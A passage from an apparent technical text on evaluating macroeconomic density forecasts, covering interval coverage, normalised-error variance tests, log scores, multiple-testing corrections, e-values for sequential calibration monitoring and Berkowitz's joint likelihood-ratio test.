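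### How wide the year-ahead distributions were

For forecasts one year ahead, Clark reports how often outcomes fell inside the 70 percent intervals. An outcome is inside the interval when its inverse-normal error is within 1.04 of zero, so these shares can be converted into rough variances if the errors are normal with mean zero. The conversion works well for one-quarter-ahead growth forecasts from the rolling steady-state model with constant variance, where coverage of 85.3 percent implies a variance of 0.51 and the reported variance is 0.517.

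The next table applies it to the year-ahead forecasts of the rolling steady-state models, with Clark's p-values for coverage in brackets.

| One year ahead | Coverage, constant variance | Implied variance | Coverage, stochastic volatility | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 81.5% (0.052) | 0.61 | 70.7% (0.923) | 0.97 |
| Unemployment | 77.2% (0.213) | 0.74 | 71.7% (0.813) | 0.93 |
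| Inflation | 82.6% (0.028) | 0.58 | 79.3% (0.074) | 0.67 |
| Federal funds rate | 83.7% (0.023) | 0.55 | 72.8% (0.706) | 0.89 |

The year-ahead results resemble the one-quarter results, except that inflation intervals stay too wide even with stochastic volatility. But the evidence is weaker. The p-value of 0.052 for growth implies a standard error of about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 if the 92 forecasts were independent. Clark also published histograms of the year-ahead PITs, but only the one-quarter histograms have bands for judging departures from uniformity.

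Hauzenberger and colleagues applied the three tests directly to year-ahead errors. They forecast each variable's value four quarters ahead, with outcomes up to the end of 2018. Their models contain 3 to 165 variables and assume constant variance. Unlike Clark, they used final-vintage data, a limitation that they argue matters less at longer horizons.

The standard models again produced variances well below one for GDP and the interest rate, but a particularly high variance for inflation. In one model with 165 variables, the interest-rate errors had a variance of 0.16. Setting small coefficients to zero raised it to about 0.5.

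Hauzenberger and colleagues kept the lag lengths that Clark chose for one-quarter errors, which are too short when year-ahead forecasts overlap fully. The short lags don't matter for the variance of 0.16. Even allowing for the overlap of an annual average, the standard error for their roughly 113 forecasts would be about 0.22, so 0.16 is nearly four standard errors below one, and the improved figure of 0.5 is still more than two below.

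They attribute the excess width at least partly to the many small, imprecisely estimated coefficients, each of which adds uncertainty to the forecast. A constant variance would also have made the later distributions too wide, even with perfectly known coefficients, because the estimation sample began in 1959 and included the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, while interest rates were close to zero for years after the financial crisis. Setting coefficients to zero narrows the distribution whichever explanation is right, so the improvement from 0.16 to 0.5 is consistent with both.

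In *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) found a much more favourable result for constant-variance models. They forecast average growth over the next four quarters, using 31 models that each add one predictor, such as an interest rate or a measure of money, to past growth. Each model assumes a normal distribution and uses the latest 40 quarters of a single data set collected in 2011. Because the forecast years overlap, they split the forecasts into four series without overlap, tested each series and adjusted for running four tests.

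Rossi and Sekhposyan tested 31 growth models for a zero mean and unit variance, rejecting 29 of them one quarter ahead but none one year ahead. An equal-weight average of the models' distributions passed every test they ran on year-ahead growth, including tests of uniformity, independence and stability over time. They conclude that a normal distribution suits growth better at one year than at one quarter.

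Low power could explain much of the difference. Each non-overlapping series contains only about 40 forecasts, and correcting for four tests lowers the threshold for each p-value to 0.0125. If the true variance were 1.5, a simple variance test would detect it in any one series about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent using all 160 one-quarter errors and a threshold of 0.05. The equal-weight average passed narrowly, with a smallest p-value of 0.02 for the mean and variance.

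The way they set the width of the forecast distributions may also have helped. They estimated the variance with the Newey-West method, which gives a result close to the ordinary variance for one-quarter errors without autocorrelation. But for overlapping year-ahead errors in the simple model of independent quarterly growth, the quantity estimated with their choice of about two lags is 2.3 times the actual variance of the error. That would make the predictive standard deviations about 1.5 times as large as they should be. Their distributions also left out uncertainty about the coefficients, which makes them too narrow. These two faults may partly cancel at one year, but only the second affects the one-quarter forecasts.

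In *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016) tested a small dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a structural model whose equations describe how households, firms and a central bank behave. They used 78 data vintages, with outcomes from the end of 1991 to early 2011, and compared versions with constant volatility, stochastic volatility and a single drop in volatility at the end of 1984.

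For output growth in the quarter one year ahead, the constant-volatility model's 70 percent intervals contained 91 percent of outcomes. When the logarithm of volatility followed a random walk, as in Clark's models, coverage was 76 percent and the intervals were almost a third shorter. The same change reduced coverage for inflation from 85 to 76 percent. The model with a single drop in volatility in 1984 came at least as close to 70 percent, with coverage of 71 percent for growth and 65 percent for inflation. So most of the improvement in coverage came from allowing for one large change in volatility rather than from the other models' extra flexibility.

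### When a bad centre hides a wrong width

The effect described earlier for Clark's two-year interest-rate forecasts also occurs at one year. The ordinary recursive VAR's year-ahead growth forecasts were 0.93 percentage points too high on average (p = 0.002), even though their 70 percent intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes, 67.4 percent (p = 0.755).

Clark's figures allow a rough reconstruction of the normalised errors. The root mean squared error was about 1.60 points, so the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.31 points. If they were normal and the intervals had a constant width, coverage of 67.4 percent implies a predictive standard deviation of about 1.56 points. Under these assumptions, the normalised errors had a mean of −0.60 and a variance of 0.70 around that mean. Without the bias, the intervals would have contained about 78 percent of outcomes.

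The average square of these errors would be $0.70+0.60^2=1.06$, so the variance test on squared errors would also have missed the fault. Only the mean test would have indicated a problem. The steady-state models were much less biased at this horizon, with average growth errors of −0.55 points for the recursive version and −0.06 for the rolling one. Their coverage of 80 and 82 percent was therefore further from 70 percent and reflected the excess width better.

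The structural model's interest-rate forecasts had a similar problem. With constant volatility, the 70 percent intervals contained 63 percent of outcomes one year ahead, which does not differ significantly from 70 percent. Too few outcomes fell in the top fifth of the forecast distributions, which suggests the forecasts tended to be too high. Random-walk volatility narrowed the intervals by 40 percent, from 3.9 to 2.4 points, but reduced the root mean squared error by only 9 percent. Coverage fell to 51 percent because the intervals were no longer wide enough to compensate for their inaccurate centres.

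The interest-rate forecasts were centred in the wrong place even before stochastic volatility was added. Adding it made the stated uncertainty too small, so coverage results alone might suggest that it caused the whole problem. A forecaster who cannot correct the centre may do better to keep the wider distribution, because it gives users a more accurate idea of how large the errors will be.

### A smaller gain in log scores

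Unlike coverage, log scores depend on how far outside the interval an outcome falls. Clark's version is minus twice the logarithm of a normal density, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much stochastic volatility improved the average score of the rolling steady-state model, with p-values in brackets.

| Improvement in score | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All four variables jointly | 1.180 (0.000) | 0.352 (0.393) |
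| GDP growth | 0.229 (0.000) | −0.021 (0.867) |
| Unemployment | 0.181 (0.001) | −0.012 (0.933) |
| Inflation | 0.107 (0.037) | 0.194 (0.024) |
| Federal funds rate | 0.886 (0.000) | 0.165 (0.510) |

On this scale, a joint gain of 1.180 means that the model with stochastic volatility typically assigned about 80 percent more density to the actual outcomes. At one year, the figure is about 19 percent. Inflation is the only variable with a clear gain at that horizon.

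The one-year result doesn't show that stochastic volatility was useless. The p-value of 0.393 implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.46 to 1.16, which almost reaches the one-quarter gain. For growth, even a real improvement would have been hard to see. If a model corrects every distribution from an implied variance of 0.61 to one, its average score improves by only

$$-\ln(0.61)-(1-0.61)\approx 0.10,$$

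which is less than the standard error of about 0.13 implied by Clark's p-value.

The results for the structural models are less favourable. Diebold and colleagues used the ordinary log score, where higher is better. One quarter ahead, the joint score was −6.41 with constant volatility and −6.22 with random-walk volatility. One year ahead, constant volatility scored higher, at −6.81 against −7.87. It also scored higher at one year when the evaluation stopped at the end of 2007, at −6.18 against −6.55, so the financial crisis does not fully explain the result.

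The variables do not show this loss when they are scored one at a time. For the full period, the year-ahead scores for growth, inflation and the interest rate add up to −6.02 with constant volatility and −5.83 with random-walk volatility. The joint score also depends on the correlations between variables implied by the model. Some combinations of outcomes must have been much less likely under the model than the separate outcomes were, and narrower distributions increase the penalty for such combinations. A model's joint forecasts can therefore get worse even when its forecasts of each variable improve.

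Hauzenberger and colleagues set small coefficients to zero in the version of their model with 165 variables and the loosest prior, which narrowed the forecast distributions. For the interest rate, where the variance of the normalised errors had been below one, this raised the year-ahead log score from 0.4 to as much as 43.0, summed over all forecasts and measured against a small benchmark model. For inflation, where the variance had been above one, it lowered the score from 0.1 to −77.5. This agreement between scores and variances is useful evidence that the variance test identified a fault that mattered for accuracy.

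### Surprises that repeat

Stochastic volatility helped least with the autocorrelation of interest-rate errors. In Clark's steady-state models with stochastic volatility, the one-quarter autocorrelation coefficient was still 0.49 with recursive estimation and 0.48 with the rolling window. It was somewhat lower in the single-variable model, at 0.33. All four versions of Diebold and colleagues' model also failed an independence test for 70 percent interest-rate intervals one quarter ahead.

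They argue that stochastic volatility can correct the width of a forecast but cannot repair a model that understates how long movements in the economy last. This is mostly right, although the recursive steady-state model's improvement from 0.67 to 0.49 suggests an indirect benefit. Allowing the variance to change gives turbulent periods less weight in estimating the coefficients, which can also improve the centre of the forecast. The recursive steady-state model's root mean squared error for the funds rate one quarter ahead fell by about 16 percent.

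The remaining autocorrelation can help explain why interest-rate intervals became too narrow at one year. With stochastic volatility, coverage fell from 89 to 55 percent in Clark's single-variable model and from 83 to 58 percent in the recursive steady-state model. Suppose each quarterly surprise moves the funds rate permanently, so that the year-ahead error is the sum of four surprises. If the model treats them as independent but they have an AR(1) coefficient of 0.494, the variance of the sum is

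$$1+2\left(0.75\times0.494+0.5\times0.494^2+0.25\times0.494^3\right)\approx2.05$$

times what the model expects. Combined with the one-quarter variance of 0.848, this gives year-ahead normalised errors a variance of about 1.7 and the 70 percent interval a coverage of 57 percent. The actual figure for the recursive model was 57.6 percent.

The same calculation gives 59 percent for the single-variable model, against actual coverage of 55 percent. It is less accurate for the rolling steady-state model, giving 60 percent against an actual 73 percent. Repeated surprises are therefore a plausible explanation for two of the three cases, but other differences between the models also matter. With constant variance, the one-quarter distributions were so wide that they hid the problem.

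Fewer studies test directly for autocorrelation at one year. Rossi and Sekhposyan could test for it properly because their four series did not overlap. For growth, only the model with the three-month Treasury bill rate failed the test on inverse-normal errors, and for inflation no single-predictor model did. But with about 40 forecasts per series, the test would reject independence only if the correlation reached roughly 0.4. They found more evidence that the models missed swings in volatility. For inflation, a test on squared deviations of the PITs rejected 11 of the 31 models.

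Hauzenberger and colleagues report high autocorrelation in their year-ahead interest-rate errors, but they tested it with the AR(1) regression meant for one-quarter forecasts. Overlap between the year-ahead forecast periods could cause part of that correlation, so the p-value is not enough to conclude that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

### Calm periods, crises and the pandemic

Rossi and Sekhposyan's favourable year-ahead results for growth may partly come from distributions that were too narrow in some years and too wide in others. When they tested whether the average squared PIT stayed constant over time, 16 of the 31 growth models failed. At the one-quarter horizon, only two models failed, and the estimated breaks were in 1985, around the start of the Great Moderation. The equal-weight average passed this test too, with a smallest p-value of 0.08.

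Clark's evaluation covers mostly calm years and ends just before output fell steeply in the last quarter of 2008, which favours models that adapt quickly to low volatility. In the structural model, the wide constant-volatility distributions assigned more density to that quarter's growth outcome than the alternatives did. Before the crisis, random-walk volatility had the better year-ahead score for growth, at −0.86 compared with −1.03 for constant volatility. Over the full period to early 2011, constant volatility scored slightly better, at −1.11 compared with −1.16 for random-walk volatility.

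Inflation fell sharply in the same quarter, and Hauzenberger and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were overconfident then and somewhat too pessimistic in the next quarter. They recommend setting small coefficients to zero if the variance of the normalised errors is well below one, and not doing so if it is above one. This is sensible as long as past variance is a guide to future variance. A forecaster who followed this advice for inflation after a long calm period would have had narrower distributions when the crisis arrived.

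None of these evaluation periods includes the pandemic, which would strongly affect any variance test. US output in the second quarter of 2020 was more than 7 percent lower than a year earlier. If a forecaster had predicted growth with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error would be at least six predictive standard deviations. Among 96 forecasts, this error would add at least $36/96\approx0.38$ to the average square. If the other errors had an average square of 0.61, the overall average would be about 0.98, and distributions that were much too wide in ordinary times would look well calibrated.

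The effect would be smaller for inverse-normal errors computed from 10,000 simulated draws. These errors cannot exceed about 3.9, so the same outcome would add at most 0.16 to the variance. Neighbouring year-ahead forecasts cover the same collapse or rebound, so several errors would be unusually large. A study that includes 2020 should therefore report the variance with and without the affected forecasts.

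## Reading many separate p-values

A test with a size of 5 percent rejects one correct model in twenty, so a researcher who runs many such tests should expect some false alarms. With $m$ independent tests, the chance that at least one rejects a correct model is $1-0.95^m$. This is 14 percent for the mean, variance and autocorrelation tests on one variable, and 46 percent for the same three tests on four variables. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate, where the family is the set of tests the researcher reads together.

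Clark's table of normalised errors contains 96 p-values, from three tests on four variables and eight models. Forty of them are below 0.05, compared with about five on average if every model were correct. These 40 include 36 of the 60 p-values for the five models with constant variance. The other 4 are among the 36 p-values for the three models with stochastic volatility, where chance alone would produce about 2. The constant-variance models clearly fail, but we cannot tell from the count which of the other four rejections to take seriously.

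### Tests that share the same surprises

The 14 percent figure is about right for the three tests on a single variable. When one-quarter-ahead forecasts are correct, the errors are independent and normal, so their sample mean is independent of their estimated variance and autocorrelation. Year-ahead forecast periods overlap, and in the simple model of independent quarterly growth this produces a correlation of about 0.3 between the estimated variance and the estimated lag-4 autocorrelation. That is too weak to change the 14 percent noticeably.

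Tests on different variables are more closely related. In a quarter when growth is unexpectedly weak, unemployment is usually unexpectedly high. If the normalised errors of two variables have correlation $r$, their sample means also have correlation $r$. The correlation between their estimated variances is $r^2$, as is the correlation between their estimated AR(1) coefficients. If $r=-0.6$, for example, $r^2$ is 0.36.

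Tests on different models are the most closely related, because every model forecasts the same outcomes. Suppose eight models are correct and their mean-test statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.9. The chance that at least one test rejects is then about 12 percent, compared with 34 percent for independent tests. But if one model fails by chance, each other model has about a 60 percent chance of failing too, instead of 5 percent. The average number of false alarms is the same as for independent tests, because false alarms occur on fewer occasions but several tend to occur together.

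All three of Clark's stochastic-volatility models have significantly autocorrelated errors for the federal funds rate. An unusual run of interest-rate surprises would have affected all three, so this is much weaker evidence than three failures in separate samples would be.

### Correcting the threshold

The Bonferroni correction divides the intended error rate by the number of tests. With three tests and a familywise rate of 5 percent, a test rejects only if its p-value is below $0.05/3\approx0.0167$. The chance of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 5 percent, however strongly the tests depend on one another.

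Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to reject more hypotheses with the same protection against false rejections. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and does not reject that hypothesis or any later one.

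The larger thresholds keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5 percent because they apply only after earlier rejections. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, it has rejected at most the $m-m_0$ false ones, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5 percent.

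Two rows of Clark's table illustrate the procedure, one for unemployment forecasts from the rolling steady-state model with stochastic volatility and the other for funds rate forecasts from the single-variable model with stochastic volatility.

| Threshold | Unemployment | Federal funds rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0167 | 0.026 (autocorrelation): stop | 0.003 (autocorrelation): reject |
| 0.025 | 0.446 (variance): not reached | 0.476 (mean): stop |
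| 0.05 | 0.910 (mean): not reached | 0.888 (variance): not reached |

The unemployment p-value of 0.026 would be significant on its own, but it is the smallest of three and is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimated coefficient is still 0.266, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.03 to 0.50, so the forecaster has reason to look for a fault even though the result doesn't establish one. For the funds rate, the autocorrelation is significant even after the correction.

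The advantage of Holm's procedure over Bonferroni appears in the funds rate forecasts of the ordinary rolling VAR, though not in either of the previous two rows. The p-values for these forecasts are 0.000 for the variance, 0.002 for autocorrelation and 0.026 for the mean. Bonferroni rejects the first two hypotheses but not the third, because 0.026 is above its threshold of 0.0167. Holm's procedure rejects all three, because its threshold rises to 0.05 after the first two rejections.

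The result also depends on the choice of family. The funds rate p-value of 0.003 leads to a rejection in a family of three tests, and in a family of all twelve tests on that model, where the first threshold is 0.0042. It does not lead to a rejection in a family of all 96 tests, where the first threshold is 0.00052. Clark reports twenty p-values in the table as 0.000, meaning below 0.0005, and these would still lead to rejections. Two of them are for the funds rate autocorrelations in the steady-state models with stochastic volatility.

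The family of tests should match the claim. Someone who asks whether one model's unemployment forecasts are calibrated needs a family of three, while someone who searches the whole table for faults and reports the most striking one needs all 96. The researcher should choose the family before seeing the p-values, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer.

When tests are closely related, both corrections are stricter than necessary, and resampling the data can recover some of the lost power. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023) do this in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* for forecasts of quantiles, such as the value that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below. For each quantile and horizon, they regress the outcome on the forecast and check whether the intercept is zero and the slope one. They combine all the deviations into one statistic and find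 its critical value with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly builds artificial samples from stretches of consecutive periods. In an application to four US series, the test rejected overall. The separate contributions to the statistic showed that the rejection came from the inflation-type series, not from industrial production or employment growth.

### Why the tests should stay separate

A researcher could avoid most of these corrections by running one joint test, such as Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test, and reading one p-value. The drawback is that very different faults can produce the same verdict. Two single-variable models in Clark's table show this:

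| | Variance | Mean | AR(1) coefficient | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, constant variance | 0.269 (0.000) | −0.089 (0.133) | 0.060 (0.537) | 0.000 |
| Federal funds rate, stochastic volatility | 0.974 (0.888) | −0.094 (0.476) | 0.333 (0.003) | 0.009 |

Both models fail the joint test at the 1 percent level. The growth forecasts were far too wide, and the forecaster could have fixed them by roughly halving every predictive standard deviation. The funds rate forecasts were about the right width, so the same change would have made them too narrow. They needed a model that adjusts faster to interest-rate surprises. Clark attributed the failure to serial correlation, a diagnosis that the joint p-value alone could not support.

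### Three p-values above 0.05

Passing all three tests does not show that a model is calibrated, because a large p-value can also mean that the data contain too little information to detect miscalibration. The funds rate variance of 0.974 in the table above has a p-value of 0.888, but its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.61 to 1.34.

Correcting for several tests makes faults even harder to find. The next table shows how often a single test detects a fault in 96 overlapping year-ahead errors, using the standard errors of a correct forecaster.

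| True fault | Threshold 0.05 | Three tests (0.0167) | Twelve tests (0.0042) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of −0.5 | 69% | 52% | 34% |
| Variance of 1.5 | 50% | 39% | 28% |

A forecaster who wants to claim that a model is calibrated therefore has an incentive to correct for as many tests as possible. Using an unnecessarily large family of tests to support that claim is as suspect as making no correction when claiming to have found a fault.

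A better way to support a claim of calibration is to state in advance how much miscalibration would be harmless, for example a variance between 0.8 and 1.25, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. The funds rate forecasts fail this check despite their p-value of 0.888. Nearly every set of year-ahead forecasts would fail too, because with 24 years of data the variance estimate has a standard error of about 0.24 even for a correct forecaster.

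### Choosing a model by its p-values

Suppose a researcher fits eight models, picks the one with the largest p-values and reports those p-values as evidence that it is calibrated. The reported test is then very unlikely to reject, even if all eight models are faulty. If each test had a 50 percent chance of detecting the fault and the tests were independent, at least one faulty model would pass 99.6 percent of the time. Real models are correlated, which makes the problem less extreme but does not remove it.

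For Clark's inflation forecasts, the variance test's p-values range from 0.000 to 0.980 across the eight models, which leaves a lot of scope for choosing a model by its p-value. The 0.980 belongs to the rolling steady-state model with stochastic volatility, and it would mean little if someone had chosen the model because of it. Clark reported all eight models and chose the preferred one's features largely on the basis of earlier research on point forecasts, so this objection does not apply to the study. It would apply to a reader who later used the table to choose a model.

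P-values are also a poor way to choose between forecasts, even if they aren't reported as tests, because they depend on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the fault. The variance of the errors is 0.675 for the ordinary rolling VAR's unemployment forecasts and 0.672 for the recursive version's inflation forecasts. The distributions were too wide by almost the same amount, but the p-values are 0.070 and 0.001 because the variance for unemployment is less precisely estimated. Choosing by p-value therefore favours forecasts whose faults are estimated less precisely. It also ignores sharpness, so a vague but calibrated forecast can be chosen over a more informative one.

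The usual remedy is to choose a model on one part of the data and test it on a later part. With year-ahead forecasts, the researcher must skip the three forecasts whose years began before the selection period ended, since they share quarters with the selection data. Splitting 96 forecasts this way leaves about 46 for the test, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the full sample. Alternatively, the researcher can fix a selection rule, such as using the model with the best log score so far, apply it each quarter to the data available then, and test the resulting forecasts. This tests the rule rather than any one model, but it uses nearly the whole sample.

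### Testing again every quarter

A central bank that publishes density forecasts will want to check them whenever new data arrive. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose someone tests the mean of independent errors at the 5 percent level after each new batch of forecasts and stops at the first rejection. With batches of equal size, the chance of rejecting correct forecasts is about 14 percent after 5 tests, 25 percent after 20 and 37 percent after 100, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of tests grows.

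E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the payoff from a bet of 1 against the null. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a forecaster's distributions are too narrow, so that outcomes land in the tails too often. The evaluator bets 1 and receives 1.5 if the PIT is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and 0.5 otherwise. If the forecaster is calibrated, each payoff has a probability of one half, so the expected payoff is 1.

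The evaluator bets all the capital on each new forecast, so the capital after many forecasts is the product of the payoffs. If 75 percent of outcomes land in the outer ranges, the capital grows by about 14 percent per forecast and typically reaches 20 after about 23 forecasts.

Against a calibrated forecaster, the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Every bet is fair or worse, so an evaluator who stops on reaching 20 has an average final capital of at most 1. If the capital reached 20 more than one time in twenty, that average would be above 1. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which bounds the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ by $\alpha$. The evaluator can therefore check the capital after every forecast, stop at any time, or continue a study past its planned end.

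The guarantee reduces power, because the true chance of reaching 20 is often well below 5 percent. In simulations with 360 independent forecasts in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, e-value tests detected wrong widths more often than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether PITs are uniform, but detected bias less often. In this comparison, the e-value tests could stop as soon as they crossed the threshold. When they used only the final e-value, they had less power than the classical tests. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes lower thresholds for monitoring periods of fixed length, based on the highest value the capital reaches during the period.

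E-values are also easy to combine. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives an example in which two laboratories obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. If their data are independent, they can multiply the two and get about 64, which is strong evidence. They can also average the two to get 8.0, which is valid however the data are related. An evaluator could therefore average e-values across GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates without knowing how their errors are correlated.

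The evaluator can keep the three properties apart by placing three separate bets. If the forecasts are correct, the normalised error $z$ is standard normal, and the ratio of any other density to the standard normal density is an e-value. A bet on a mean of $\mu$, for example, pays

$$\exp\left(\mu z-\tfrac12\mu^2\right).$$

With $\mu=-0.3$, an error of $-2$ multiplies the stake by 1.74 and an error of $+1$ multiplies it by 0.71. Bets on a variance other than one and on dependence on the previous error use similar ratios. The bet that matches the fault usually grows fastest, but the diagnosis is imperfect because distributions that are too narrow also give the bet on the mean a small advantage.

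### Year-ahead forecasts and the evidence from inflation

Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so four successive bets can win together even if the forecaster is correct. Multiplying the payoffs from every quarter therefore does not work, because the expected value of the product can exceed one. Grob and colleagues instead multiply the payoffs only within each of their non-overlapping series and then average the products.

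This average is a valid e-value on a date chosen in advance, but not if the evaluator decides when to stop after seeing the data, because by then the evaluator has news about forecasts whose outcomes are still incomplete. For valid continuous monitoring, the evaluator can take the highest value that each series has reached so far, average these values and divide by $e\ln h$, where $e\approx2.718$ and $h$ is the horizon in periods. For a 5 percent test, the average of the highest values must reach 75 instead of 20 with quarterly year-ahead forecasts, and 135 with monthly ones.

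Grob and colleagues tested nine models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland at horizons of 1 to 12 months, each time betting on the kind of fault visible in the earlier PITs. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the table compares the highest e-value with the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the whole sample.

| One month ahead | US: p-value | US: highest e-value | Euro area: p-value | Euro area: highest e-value |
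|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in inflation | 0.158 | 1,870 | 0.657 | 1,210 |
| Autoregression in changes | 0.260 | 18,200 | 0.517 | 200 |
| VAR (Minnesota prior) | 0.381 | $1.9\times10^{22}$ | 0.205 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.097 | 97,000 | 0.815 | $1.9\times10^{7}$ |
| Random forest | 0.000 | $4.7\times10^{14}$ | 0.004 | 113 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects only the random forest at the 5 percent level, while every e-value in the table is above 100, the threshold for a 1 percent test. The e-values also show that the evidence against calibration came mainly during the 2008–2009 financial crisis for the US VARs and during the post-pandemic inflation surge for the euro area models. Over the whole sample, long periods of good calibration diluted these episodes.

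Checking an e-value repeatedly as data arrive doesn't raise the chance of a false rejection, but testing many models does. Nine models and three regions give 27 one-month series, so a Bonferroni correction raises the e-value needed to reject at the 5 percent level from 20 to 540. The euro area autoregression and random forest would then pass the calibration test.

Grob and colleagues conclude that the simpler models often quantified uncertainty most reliably. The one-month results only partly support this, because both simple models in the table fail for the United States even at the stricter threshold. At twelve months, their highest US e-values were only 40 and 6, but each of the twelve series has fewer than 40 forecasts at that horizon, so the test may have lacked power. The VARs were so overconfident at twelve months that their e-values still exceeded $10^{31}$. Comparing these results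 with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is of little use at the longer horizons, because that test assumes independent PITs and the forecasts overlap.

An e-value can fall because a model's fault has changed direction, so a fall is not evidence that the model has recovered. The US factor model's distributions were too wide in the 1990s, and the e-value rose. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, and the e-value fell because the method was still betting that they were too wide. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* gives a clearer example, using wind speed forecasts for the German city of Schwerin. The e-value passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then dropped almost to zero when the bias changed direction. The two biases nearly cancelled, so the PIT histogram for the full period looks almost flat. The 2011 rejection remains valid because a calibrated forecaster would have had at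 most a one in 10 million chance of ever producing an e-value that high.

After a collapse like this, the remaining capital is too small to reveal a new fault quickly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes e-values that accumulate evidence only from a chosen date onwards. An evaluator who doesn't know when a fault might begin can divide the initial stake among several starting dates, add up the results and still keep the 5 percent guarantee. Using more starting dates leaves less capital for each bet, so a fault that begins at any one of them takes longer to detect.

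## Joint tests, and the faults they still miss

A joint test checks several properties of the normalised errors at once and gives a single p-value. The best-known joint test for one-step-ahead forecasts comes from Berkowitz and checks whether the errors have zero mean, unit variance and no first-order autocorrelation. Forecast distributions can satisfy all three conditions and still have the wrong shape, miss changes in volatility or leave out useful information. Each of these faults needs another test.

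### One likelihood, three restrictions

The joint test starts from a model that allows for all three faults, a first-order autoregression with normal shocks:

$$z_t-\mu=\rho\,(z_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Correct one-step-ahead forecasts imply $\mu=0$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0$. Given the previous error, $z_t$ is normal with mean $\mu+\rho(z_{t-1}-\mu)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the log-likelihood of all $T$ errors is

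$$L(\mu,\sigma^2,\rho)=\ln p(z_1)-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left[\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\left(z_t-\mu-\rho(z_{t-1}-\mu)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The first error has no predecessor, so $p(z_1)$ is the long-run density of the series, a normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. The evaluator finds the values $\hat\mu$, $\hat\sigma^2$ and $\hat\rho$ that make $L$ as large as possible and computes

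$$LR=2\left[L(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2,\hat\rho)-L(0,1,0)\right].$$

If the forecasts are correct, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each parameter that the null hypothesis fixes. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds 7.81.

The statistic nearly splits into three separate tests. Leave out the special treatment of the first error, which matters little. At the maximum, the squared residuals average $\hat\sigma^2$, so twice the log-likelihood gap is $T$ times the average of $z^2$, minus 1, minus $\ln\hat\sigma^2$. Write $m$ for the sample mean and $v$ for the variance around it. The average of $z^2$ is then $v+m^2$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is about $v(1-\hat\rho^2)$, which gives

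$$LR\approx T\left[m^2+(v-1-\ln v)-\ln(1-\hat\rho^2)\right].$$

The three terms in the joint test measure bias, wrong width and autocorrelation. For Clark's single-variable model of the federal funds rate with stochastic volatility, the normalised errors have a mean of −0.094, a variance of 0.974 and an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.333. With 95 errors, the terms are 0.8, 0.03 and 11.2. Their sum of 12.0 has a p-value of 0.007, close to the 0.009 that Clark reports, and autocorrelation accounts for 93 percent of it. Anyone who reports the joint test can also report the three terms without further calculation.

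Whether the joint test has more power than separate tests depends on how many faults the forecasts have. If the only fault is a mean of −0.3 and the sample has 95 one-quarter-ahead errors, the joint test detects it about 69 percent of the time. A separate mean test detects it about 83 percent of the time, or 70 percent with the Bonferroni threshold for three tests. If the mean, variance and autocorrelation are each off by two standard errors, the joint test rejects about 84 percent of the time, while at least one of the three Bonferroni-corrected tests rejects about 72 percent of the time.

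### Simulations with an option portfolio

Berkowitz tried the joint test on simulated forecasts for a portfolio of three call options, contracts that give the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. The correct forecaster valued them with the Black-Scholes formula, which is exact in the simulated market. Another forecaster used a straight-line approximation instead. With 100 observations and a nominal size of 5 percent, the test rejected the straight-line forecasts 88 percent of the time.

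Two interval tests rejected them at most 0.8 percent of the time. One test only counts how often losses exceed a limit that they should exceed 5 percent or 1 percent of the time if the model is correct, and the other also checks whether these breaches cluster. In 100 observations, a correct model produces about five breaches of the 5 percent limit or one of the 1 percent limit, so the tests have very little data.

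The comparison is less relevant to the 70 percent intervals common in macroeconomic studies. If 100 independent errors have a variance of 0.5, a simple test of 70 percent coverage detects the fault about 97 percent of the time. Using the whole distribution helps most when the alternative is to count rare events.

The joint test also rejected the correct model too often, 6.6 percent of the time with 100 observations, 11 percent with 150 and 9.6 percent with 250. This excess is too small to explain a rejection rate of 88 percent, but it matters for a p-value near 0.05.

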